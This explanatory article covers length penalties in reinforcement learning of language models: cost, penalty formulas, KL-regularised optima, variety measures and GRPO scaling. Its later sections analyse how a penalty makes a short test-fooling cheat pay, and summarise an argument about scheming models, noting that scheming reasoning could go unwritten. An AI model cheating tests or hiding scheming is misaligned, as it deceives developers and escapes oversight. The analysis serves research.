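# Length penalties in the training of language models and their effects on cost, gaming of the reward, and exploration

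## What a length penalty is and why developers use one

A length penalty is any term in a language model's training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. Developers apply it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every piece of text the model writes, and a cruder one gives no score to an answer that runs past a limit. Developers usually use a length penalty to save money, because a model costs more to run the more it writes. But the penalty also affects which high-scoring behaviours the model keeps after training, and how much its attempts at a problem differ.

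### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Developers measure length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, puts a token at roughly four characters or 0.75 English words, so 4,000 tokens are about 3,000 words. A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, and appends it to the text. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. In models that reason before they answer, the rollout also includes the written reasoning, called the chain of thought, which can take up most of its length.

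Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe training as a loop. The policy generates several rollouts for each prompt, a reward function scores them, an update makes the better-scoring ones more probable, and the updated policy generates the next batch. The size and direction of the push that a rollout receives is its advantage. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this work, the advantage compares a rollout with the others for the same prompt:

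$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one rollout in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four earn the same, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, although the developer has paid to generate it.

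For mathematics and programming, the score is often a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking whether the final number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests. Where no such check exists, developers can train a reward model, a second model that learns from human choices between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Either way, the score commonly arrives once, at the end of the response. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write this outcome-level reward as zero at every token except the last, so the reward itself does not show which earlier tokens helped.

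Many training set-ups also keep the policy close to a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. They subtract β × KL from the objective, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two probability distributions differ and β, the KL coefficient, sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A high β keeps the policy's behavior close to the reference policy's, including its typical response length.

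### Why responses grow

Under a plain correctness reward, a right answer earns 1 whether it takes 300 tokens or 9,000. This difference in length is slack, meaning that the objective neither rewards nor punishes it. Responses have still often grown longer during training, for reasons that depend on where the reward comes from.

With a reward model, part of the cause is the preference data. People who compare two answers tend to choose the longer one, perhaps because it looks more thorough. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to score length along with quality, a fault known as length bias. The policy then gets a higher reward for longer answers.

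A verifiable reward can also make answers longer, even though it doesn't favor length in itself. In a longer chain of thought, the model has room to check a step or drop a failed approach and try another, which gives it more chances to reach an answer that earns the reward. Rollouts with extra attempts succeed more often on hard problems, so the update makes extra attempts more likely in general. *Stop Overthinking* (Sui, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose responses lengthened and whose benchmark scores improved during training. But in one set of experiments the survey covers, reinforcement learning did not reliably make chains of thought longer or more complex.

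Some of the added text is clearly unnecessary. When Sui and colleagues asked two reasoning models in March 2025 whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, Alibaba's QwQ-32B took 19 seconds and DeepSeek-R1 took 42. A second survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), relays the observation that the first solution in a chain of thought is correct in most cases and that later ones add little accuracy. If so, a penalty could remove a good deal of text with little loss of accuracy. But a second check that confirms the answer looks redundant only in hindsight. Checking also catches the error in the minority of cases where the first solution is wrong, and a penalty on total length applies equally to checks that confirm an answer and checks that correct one.

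### What a generated token costs

Customers pay per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model current in November 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens (the text the customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model generates). At that rate, a 4,000-token answer costs $0.16 and a 1,000-token answer costs $0.04, a difference of $120,000 over a million answers. These prices are not the developer's own costs, but output is priced at five times input for this model and the other Claude models on Anthropic's price list. Differences in how hardware processes input and output explain at least part of that gap.

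A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it must write an answer one token at a time because each step takes the previous step's token as input. An answer of *n* tokens therefore needs *n* steps in series, and *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that adding parallel hardware does not remove that wait for a single answer. Other things equal, a 4,000-token answer takes about four times as long to write as a 1,000-token answer.

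Each token also occupies memory until the response is finished. To avoid recomputing earlier work, the model stores sets of numbers called keys and values for every token so far in the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, needs 327,680 bytes per token. A 4,000-token answer therefore takes up about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 0.33 for a 1,000-token one. The model reads the whole cache to generate each new token, so total reading grows roughly with the square of the response's length, not counting the prompt. A response four times as long requires about sixteen times as much reading.

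That factor of sixteen overstates the effect on cost for short answers. Singh finds that below a certain context length, which depends on the hardware, reading the model's weights (140 gigabytes for Llama-3-70B) accounts for most of the memory traffic, and the cache matters little. But a server that answers many users at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them, while each response needs its own cache. At 128,000 tokens, one response's cache takes up 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte accelerator, which leaves less room for other responses' caches.

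Long responses are also expensive in training, where the longest ones matter more than the average ones. In synchronous training, each update starts only after every rollout in the batch has finished. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generating rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for workloads with long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. They themselves measured 49% over the first 60 steps of a run with shorter responses, and 58% when they switched to a variant with long chains of thought. *SortedRL* (2026) describes a batch of 512 rollouts in which 80% finished within 3,000 tokens, while about 5%, some 26 rollouts, could run on to the token limit, leaving much of the hardware idle in the meantime. A penalty that shortens typical responses but not those 26 would cut customers' bills but do little to shorten a training step.

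Developers can also advertise brevity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced two models in November 2026, promotes better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A length penalty is one way to achieve this, though a more capable model may also need fewer steps without one.

### The forms of the penalty

The linear penalty is

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \lambda \times \text{tokens}$$

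where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ, the penalty coefficient, is the reward lost per generated token. Take λ = 0.0001. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.9 and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.6; wrong answers of the same lengths earn −0.1 and −0.4. Further reasoning then pays only while each added token raises the chance of success by more than λ. The formula also rewards brevity in failure: on a problem that the model has no hope of solving, the best-paid response is to give up at once.

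A correctness-conditioned penalty removes that incentive by charging for length only when the answer is right. Sui and colleagues give the form

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} \times (1 - \alpha f(\text{tokens}))$$

in which α sets the size of the penalty and *f* can be any function that rises with length, say from 0 to 1. With α = 0.4 and an *f* that climbs in a straight line to 1 at 4,000 tokens, correct answers earn 0.9 and 0.6 as before, but every wrong answer earns 0, however long. As long as α stays below 1, a correct answer always beats a wrong one.

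Neither formula allows for the fact that 4,000 tokens may be long for one problem and short for another. A group-relative penalty takes its scale from the other rollouts for the same prompt, for instance

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} + w\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right)$$

where *L* is the rollout's length, *L*<sub>min</sub> and *L*<sub>max</sub> are the shortest and longest in the group, and *w* is a weight. In a group with lengths of 1,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, the bracket comes to +½, 0 and −½. The method O1-Pruner instead compares the response with one from a fixed reference model. Its length term is the reference length divided by the response's length, minus 1, so halving the reference length earns +1 and doubling it costs ½. A separate term compares accuracy with the reference model's, to discourage brevity at the expense of right answers.

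Another option is to put the target into the prompt. The method L1 appends an instruction to think for *N* tokens and rewards the model for complying:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \alpha \times |N - \text{tokens}|$$

When the penalty depends on how far an answer is from a requested length of *N* tokens, an answer 500 tokens too short loses as much reward as one 500 tokens too long. This trains the model to match the requested length, not necessarily to be brief, so whether it saves money depends on the *N* the user chooses.

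Truncation needs no coefficient. The reward is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases}\text{correctness} & \text{if tokens} \le L_{\text{limit}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, describe one such method, ThinkPrune, which sets a strict cap during training and discards whatever the model generates beyond it. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns the same reward at 400 tokens as at 3,999, but an answer of 4,001 tokens earns nothing. The cap limits the length of the longest rollout, which a synchronous training step has to wait for. However, Li and colleagues say that a fixed budget often cuts off reasoning that the answer needed. A gentler design, which Sui and colleagues also list, changes the reward along a cosine curve as length increases. It has separate settings for correct and wrong answers, and a fixed penalty for rollouts that reach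 the maximum length.

A developer can also vary the charge with the difficulty of the problem. If *p* is the share of a prompt's rollouts that are correct, a simple version is

$$\text{reward} = \text{correctness} - \lambda \times p \times \text{tokens}$$

so a problem that the model always solves carries the full price per token, and one that it solves one time in ten carries a tenth of it. The method DAST puts difficulty into the budget. It sets a target length between the average length of the correct responses and the maximum allowed. If *p* serves as the weight on the former, an average of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 8,000 give a target of 1,700 tokens for a problem with *p* = 0.9, and of 6,250 for one with *p* = 0.25. DAST uses the target to build pairs of preferred and rejected responses, from which the model then learns, so the effect resembles that of a length penalty without an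 explicit term in a reward.

All of these leave somebody to choose the number that sets the strength, and a value that suits the start of training may be wrong by the end, when the model's abilities and its typical length have changed. LEASH, the method of Li and colleagues, has the developer choose an average length and adjusts λ to reach it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\text{average tokens}}{\text{target}} - 1\right)$$

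where η is a step size. In their runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the target was 4,000 tokens, λ started at 0.1 and η was 0.005. An average of 6,000 tokens would therefore raise λ to 0.1025 after one step, and an average below 4,000 would lower it. They keep λ between 0 and 1.

The reward that uses this λ differs from the linear formula in two details. Li and colleagues score a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, then subtract λ × max(0, tokens/target − 1). The "max" ensures that the penalty applies only to responses longer than the target; without it, a very short response would earn a bonus. They also clip the result to the range from −1 to 1 to avoid very large updates. Because a wrong answer already scores −1, the clip cancels any length penalty on it, so in effect LEASH penalizes excess length only in correct answers.

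### Measuring variety

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy samples. If the rollouts for a prompt hardly differ, the policy can learn little from comparing them, so researchers track how varied the samples are. They use several measures of variety, and a length penalty can raise some and lower others.

Token entropy is the policy's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over a response. A choice that is certain has 0 bits of entropy, and an even choice between two tokens has 1 bit. Sequence entropy is the uncertainty over whole responses, which is the sum of the next-token uncertainties. Suppose a policy writes ten tokens, each an even choice between two. Its token entropy is 1 bit, its sequence entropy is 10 bits, and it has 1,024 equally likely responses. If a penalty shortens the responses to four such tokens, token entropy stays at 1 bit, but sequence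 entropy drops to 4 bits and the number of possible responses to 16. Now suppose the ten tokens still average 1 bit, but some are more predictable than others. If the penalty removed mainly the predictable ones and the remaining four averaged 1.5 bits, token entropy would rise by half, while sequence entropy would fall to 6 bits.

The third measure, pass@k, is about success: it is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1, as Zhu and Li note. For a single problem and independent samples,

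$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

where *q* is the chance that one sample is correct. If one response in sixteen is right both before and after the shortening in the example above, pass@8 is about 40% both times, even though 1,024 possible responses have become 16. So a fall in sequence entropy need not cost anything in pass@k.

Two policies can have the same accuracy but different pass@4. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time. Its accuracy is 50% and its pass@4 is about 94%. A second policy that always solves the first problem and never the second also has an accuracy of 50%, but its pass@4 is only 50%, because it fails the second problem however many times it is sampled. Entropy may not reflect this difference, because a model can word the same wrong solution in many ways.

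Whether a length penalty is worth using depends on three things. The first is how much it saves in tokens, money and training time, and how much accuracy is lost as a result. The second is which ways of gaming the reward it discourages and which it encourages. A penalty discourages padding, but it also discourages a model from checking its work, and it makes reward hacking (gaining reward without doing what the developers meant the reward to measure) relatively more attractive wherever the hack takes fewer tokens than the honest solution. The third is how much of the variety among a model's attempts it removes, including attempts that later training would have needed.

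## Which answers a penalised objective prefers in theory

The best length for an answer under a linear penalty depends on the problem. Suppose a model can answer in 200, 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. On an easy problem, those answers are right 70%, 90% and 92% of the time. On a hard problem, they are right 5%, 30% and 60% of the time. These made-up numbers follow the usual pattern, in which extra reasoning helps a lot on hard problems and soon stops helping on easy ones.

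The expected reward of each answer is its chance of being right minus λ × tokens. Two answers therefore earn the same when

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{difference in accuracy}}{\text{difference in tokens}}$$

On the easy problem, going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens adds 2 points of accuracy, so those two answers tie at λ = 0.02/3,000, or about 0.0000067. Going from 200 to 1,000 tokens adds 20 points, so those two tie at λ = 0.20/800 = 0.00025. The 4,000-token answer scores highest when λ is below the first value, the 1,000-token answer when λ is between the two, and the 200-token answer when λ is above the second. On the hard problem, going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens adds 30 points and going from 200 to 1,000 adds 25, so the ties are at 0.0001 and about 0.00031.

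| λ | Easy, 200 tokens | Easy, 1,000 | Easy, 4,000 | Hard, 200 tokens | Hard, 1,000 | Hard, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.00005 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.00015 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

At λ = 0.00005, the best policy gives the middle answer to the easy problem and the long answer to the hard one. It saves 3,000 tokens on the easy problem but loses 2 points of accuracy. At λ = 0.00015, the middle answer is best on both. Nothing changes on the easy problem, but accuracy on the hard one falls from 60% to 30%. A developer who tested only easy problems would see 90% accuracy at both settings and miss this drop.

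### The coefficient as a price

A developer may care less about λ than about getting the highest accuracy while keeping the average answer within a token budget. This problem is closely related to maximising the penalised objective. If half the prompts are easy and half are hard, the best policy passes through five combinations as λ rises from zero.

| λ | Easy answer | Hard answer | Average length | Average accuracy |
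|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0000067 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 76% |
| 0.0000067 to 0.0001 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 75% |
| 0.0001 to 0.00025 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 0.00025 to 0.00031 | 200 | 1,000 | 600 | 50% |
| above 0.00031 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 37.5% |

Each row shows the highest accuracy possible at its average length. Giving the long answer to the easy problem and the middle answer to the hard one would also average 2,500 tokens, but accuracy would be 61% instead of 75%. A single λ avoids that waste because it penalises every token equally on every problem, so the policy uses tokens where they add the most accuracy.

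Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set up training this way in *LACONIC*, maximizing expected reward subject to an average token budget *B*. They treat λ as the multiplier on that constraint and describe an increase in λ as a rise in the "effective price of tokens". The budget applies to the average over all prompts, since an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic. Like LEASH, their method adjusts λ during training to hold the average length at the target. Their λ multiplies length as a fraction of the budget, so dividing it by *B* gives the penalty per token. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, their λ = 0.2 means a penalty of 0.0001 per token.

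In the example, a budget of 2,000 tokens falls between two rows of the table. The best policy for that budget gives the hard problem its long answer (4,000 tokens) two-thirds of the time and its middle answer (1,000 tokens) the rest, for an average accuracy of 70%. This requires λ to be exactly 0.0001, where the two answers score equally. With a slightly higher λ the policy always gives the middle answer, and with a slightly lower one it always gives the long answer. An adaptive λ would have to fluctuate around 0.0001.

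Even so, Liu and colleagues found that a linear length penalty pushed their policy towards extremely short responses, so they penalise only tokens beyond the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens in the example, the 200-token and 1,000-token answers both incur no penalty, so the short one never scores higher, however large λ is. The 1,000-token answers still start to score higher than the long ones at the same values of λ as before.

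A high enough λ could still make a short wrong answer score above a long correct one. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues cap λ at *B*/(*L*<sub>max</sub> − *B*), where *L*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum response length. For a budget of 1,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is one third, or about 0.00033 per token. That is more than three times the penalty at which the objective stops favouring the long answer to the hard problem, so the cap does not prevent the 30-point loss. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, penalising only the tokens over budget lowers expected reward by at most *B*/*L*<sub>max</sub>, compared with the best policy that meets the budget. In one of their runs, the budget was 2,000 and the training limit about 4,000, so the bound was about 50 points. They call the bound conservative and often loose.

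A uniform penalty per token gives the best average accuracy for the number of tokens used, but it can eliminate the long answers that the hardest problems need. Suppose that on a third problem, increasing the answer from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens raises the success rate by 10 points. Above λ = 0.00000625, the penalty on the extra tokens outweighs this gain, and that threshold is lower than the λ needed to shorten the easy answer at all. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that a fixed coefficient mild enough for hard problems is often too weak to cut redundancy on easy ones. Penalties that are lighter on harder problems can keep the 20,000-token answer, but they give somewhat lower average accuracy per token. This is reasonable if solving a hard problem is worth more than solving an easy one.

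### Why the penalty changes the optimal policy

Engineers have long used reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide a learner towards a goal, but it can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

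Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and for every move from state *s* to state *s′* add

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, meaning no discount, a trip that returns to its starting point gains nothing, because the increases and decreases in potential cancel. Riding in circles no longer pays. More generally, the potential of the current state is the same whatever the learner does next, so subtracting it lowers the value of every option equally and leaves their ranking alone.

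A charge per token looks as if it might be a reward of this kind. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Let the potential be −λ × tokens so far. Each new token then lowers the potential by λ, which is exactly the charge. The difficulty comes at the end of the response. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that stops. With γ = 1, almost everything cancels and leaves

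$$\text{shaped return} = \text{original return} + \Phi(\text{final state}) - \Phi(\text{first state})$$

The first state is the prompt, which is the same for every response, so only the final state's potential can affect the ranking. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 and the other 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, their shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the ending worth 0 ranks higher. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

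For a length penalty, this would mean returning the deducted reward at the end of the answer. At λ = 0.0001, a 4,000-token answer would lose 0.0001 on each of its first 3,999 tokens and get 0.3999 back with the last one. Every answer would therefore have the same total reward as without a penalty. The penalty might change how fast the model learned, but the best policy would give answers no shorter than before.

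Length penalties used in practice do not cancel out over the course of an answer, so they change the objective. Ng and colleagues show that for any added reward that does not come from a potential, there are tasks in which it makes a worse policy optimal. But at λ = 0.000005, the long answer remains the best on both problems in the example. Once λ is high enough to shorten any answer, the policy that maximises the penalised reward no longer maximises accuracy, unless the removed tokens contributed nothing to it.

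### The optimum with a KL term

So far, the best policy always uses one length for a given problem, except at an exact tie. The KL term, which keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, leaves some probability on the others. Take a single prompt. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability of response *y* under the reference policy, π(*y*) its probability under the trained policy, and *R*(*y*) its reward after the penalty. The objective is

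$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the maximum. Attach a multiplier μ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

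Since β and μ are the same for every response, solving for π(*y*) gives π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β), up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it. With a linear length penalty it becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{\text{correctness} - \lambda \times \text{tokens}}{\beta}\right)$$

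If two answers are both correct and one is 3,000 tokens longer, their correctness terms cancel, and the penalty multiplies the odds of the longer one by exp(−3,000λ/β). With λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, this factor is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05. If both answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy gives the longer one about once for every twenty times it gives the shorter. With the same λ and β = 0.001, the factor is e<sup>−300</sup>, or about 10<sup>−130</sup>, and the optimal policy almost never gives the longer answer. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports a KL coefficient this low, 0.001, for a training run with length control.

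The strength of the effect therefore depends on the ratio λ/β, so a developer who reports only λ has not given enough information to predict the result. For the same λ, an answer's odds relative to an equally correct one halve with every 693 additional tokens at β = 0.1, and with every seven at β = 0.001.

The KL term can also penalise length by itself. The KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that this sum is the response's length times the average contribution. At a fixed β, longer responses therefore receive a larger penalty. If the policy's tokens diverge from the reference by an average of 0.001 each and β is 0.1, the KL term subtracts 0.0001 per token, as much as the length penalty in the example. Averaging the KL over tokens removes this dependence on length, but it changes what β means,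 and the formula above, which uses the KL of the whole response, no longer holds exactly.

The formula also assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response, which no real model can do. Suppose the reference policy uses the three lengths equally often on the hard problem, which makes its accuracy about 32%. With λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a policy that is right more than 99.9% of the time, and a quarter of its answers are only 200 tokens long. It does this by picking out the 5% of short answers that are right. A model could do that on a training problem whose answer it had memorized, but on a new problem it has to work out which answer is right.

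In a more realistic version, the policy chooses only the length, and the success rates stay fixed. The optimal shares of the three lengths are then about 8%, 46% and 46%, and accuracy is 42%. So the formula is most informative for comparing responses that the model can already produce and that earn the same reward, such as the two correct answers above.

### Slack and ties

Without a length penalty or a KL term, the objective does not favour any correct answer over another. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that infinitely many policies then reach the maximum expected reward. A policy that always repeats the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its answers over every correct response the original model could give.

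A KL term breaks this tie in favour of variety. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If one correct proof is twice as likely as another under the reference policy, it is also twice as likely under the optimum. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has a similar theorem for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers.

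With a length penalty, correct answers no longer earn the same reward, and the shortest earns the most. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation whose formula applies to any kind of output, shows that when a single output has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that output as β approaches zero. So while a low β preserves the mix of correct answers when there is no length penalty, adding a penalty makes it eliminate all of them except the shortest.

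Dymetman uses a toy model with three correct answers, to which the restricted reference policy gives probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. If their lengths are 4,000, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, then with λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.1 the probabilities become 2%, 88% and 10%. The entropy over the three answers falls from 1.52 bits to 0.60, although all three are correct.

Sequence entropy also tends to fall simply because a shorter response has fewer next-token entropies to sum. The drop is small only if the removed text was almost fully predictable. Cutting 3,000 tokens removes 900 bits if they average 0.3 bits each, but only 30 bits if they are boilerplate at 0.01 bits each. Which kind of token a penalty removes has to be measured, because it does not follow from the theory.

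### Padding and cheats

A length penalty removes some gaming of the reward. Suppose a reward model gives an extra 0.2 to an answer with 1,000 tokens of padding. The padding raises the penalised reward only if 1,000λ is less than 0.2. A λ above 0.0002 therefore removes the incentive to pad, but in the three-answer example it also halves accuracy on the hard problem. A developer who uses the same coefficient for both kinds of prompt might have to choose between tolerating the padding and losing the long solutions.

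The same penalty makes a short cheat more attractive. Suppose an honest solution to a programming task takes 3,000 tokens, and a cheat that fools the tests takes 300. Without a penalty, both receive a reward of 1. At λ = 0.0001, the honest solution receives 0.70 and the cheat receives 0.97, an advantage of 0.27 for the cheat. A correctness-conditioned penalty doesn't help, because the cheat passes the tests and is therefore scored as correct.

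How much this matters depends on how likely the cheat was under the reference policy. If that policy gives the honest solution 1,000 times as often as the cheat, the KL-regularised optimum without a penalty keeps that ratio. With λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, the penalty multiplies the cheat's odds by e<sup>2.7</sup>, about 15, and the ratio falls to 67. With the same λ and β = 0.001, the optimal policy almost always cheats.

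Better tests can offset the cheat's advantage. If they sometimes catch the cheat and score it 0, the honest solution has the higher average reward once the detection rate exceeds 27%. Without a length penalty, any detection rate above zero would be enough. These figures assume that the honest solution always works. If it works only 60% of the time, its average reward is 0.30, and the tests have to catch two cheats in three. The length penalty can also favour the honest solution. A cheat that needs 5,000 tokens, perhaps because the model must first work out how the tests run, earns 0.2 less.

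### The speed argument about scheming

A related argument applies to a more serious kind of misbehaviour, scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability that training produces a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train an advanced, goal-directed model that understands its situation. He counts speed as one consideration against this outcome, because a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It must work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal, and it must keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. All of this uses computation that could have gone into the task.

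Carlsmith roughly estimates that a schemer would use about 0.1% of its available computation deciding to perform well, assuming the decision takes ten steps in a network that can perform just under 10,000 steps in series per input. He also considers whether training might favour schemers because many simple goals would lead to scheming, and estimates that a simpler goal might save 0.0001% of the model's parameters. His best guess is that the extra computation disadvantages schemers more than the simpler goal helps them. He suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure, though too much pressure would make the models less capable in general.

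He gives the argument limited weight. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and says both effects could easily be lost in the noise from other choices, such as how much room a model gets for written reasoning or when training stops. The loss of speed matters only if training has so little slack that a difference of 0.1% affects the outcome. He finds none of the arguments in this part of his report highly forceful.

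A length penalty is one way to reduce slack, but it applies to tokens, while Carlsmith's estimate concerns computation inside the network. If the extra reasoning took 0.1% of a 4,000-token response, it would add four tokens and lower the reward by 0.0004 at λ = 0.0001. Fifty tokens of written scheming would lower it by 0.005. In the KL-regularised optimum, that reduction multiplies the odds of the response by 0.95 at β = 0.1 and by less than 0.01 at β = 0.001, so a strong enough penalty could in theory eliminate such text. But a schemer that did the same reasoning without writing it down would incur no penalty for it, so a length penalty might remove the written evidence of scheming without removing the scheming. Carlsmith notes that a model could also store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time.

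### What training reaches

These results describe the best policy under some objective. Actual training makes a limited number of updates from a limited number of rollouts and may stop far from that policy. Suppose the reference policy produces the 300-token cheat once in a million responses. At λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.001, the optimal policy almost always cheats. But in a run of 100,000 rollouts, the cheat has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all, unless training on other behaviour makes it more likely. If it never appears, the model cannot learn it from the reward.

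Whether early training pushes towards longer or shorter responses depends on what the policy samples. *Cliff* (2026) shows that GRPO without a length penalty pushes towards longer responses exactly when the correct rollouts in a group are longer than the wrong ones. In the three-answer example, if the policy starts by using each length equally often, correct answers to the easy problem average about 1,870 tokens and wrong ones 1,000. GRPO would therefore lengthen the answers, even though the longest is only 2 points better than the middle one. With a different starting mix of lengths, GRPO could shorten them instead.

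Li and colleagues trained LEASH without a KL term, so the formula for the optimum does not apply to their models. Their starting λ amounts to a penalty of 0.000025 per excess token, which is small, especially compared with the 2-point difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one. But without a KL term, nothing in the objective preserves variety among correct answers within the target length, so the course of training determines which ones the model keeps.

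Even with a KL term, a policy can lose variety that the formula would preserve. Dymetman attributes this to the limits of real models. When a model cannot represent the ideal mix of correct answers, a low β favours whichever available policy is right most often, even if it nearly always gives the same answer. In his toy model, the objective at low β ranks a policy that is right 98% of the time and gives one answer 88% of the time above a policy that is right 93% of the time and keeps nearly all of the original mix. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing expected reward. In its account, a KL term counteracts this effect without removing the cause, and only if the developer tunes it carefully.

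Both accounts predict that variety can collapse without a length penalty. If a model trained with a penalty gives nearly identical answers, the penalty may not be responsible. To find out, researchers would have to compare that model with one trained the same way but with λ = 0.

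## How group-based training changes the strength of the penalty

GRPO turns a rollout's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes whatever all the rollouts share, such as the point for correctness when every answer is correct. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the remaining differences to roughly the same size in every group. A length penalty usually creates small differences in reward, so the division can make the penalty much stronger than you would expect from its coefficient.

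### When every answer is correct

Suppose a model solves a problem four times, in 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. The table shows the advantages under a linear penalty at two values of λ.

| Tokens | Reward, λ = 0.0001 | Minus the mean | Advantage | Reward, λ = 0.00001 | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | +0.075 | +1.34 | 0.995 | +0.0075 | +1.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | +0.025 | +0.45 | 0.990 | +0.0025 | +0.45 |
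| 1,500 | 0.85 | −0.025 | −0.45 | 0.985 | −0.0025 | −0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | −0.075 | −1.34 | 0.980 | −0.0075 | −1.34 |

Cutting λ to a tenth also cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, from 0.056 to 0.0056, so the advantages stay the same. In general, a correct answer of *L* tokens in such a group has the advantage

$$\frac{-\lambda(L-\bar L)}{\lambda\sigma_L+\epsilon}\approx-\frac{L-\bar L}{\sigma_L}$$

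where *L̄* and σ<sub>L</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive this cancellation for a penalty on the text a model writes after it first reaches its final answer. The coefficient matters again only when λσ<sub>L</sub> is about as small as ε. Here σ<sub>L</sub> is 559 tokens, so if ε is one millionth, λ would have to be around 0.00000001 or lower.

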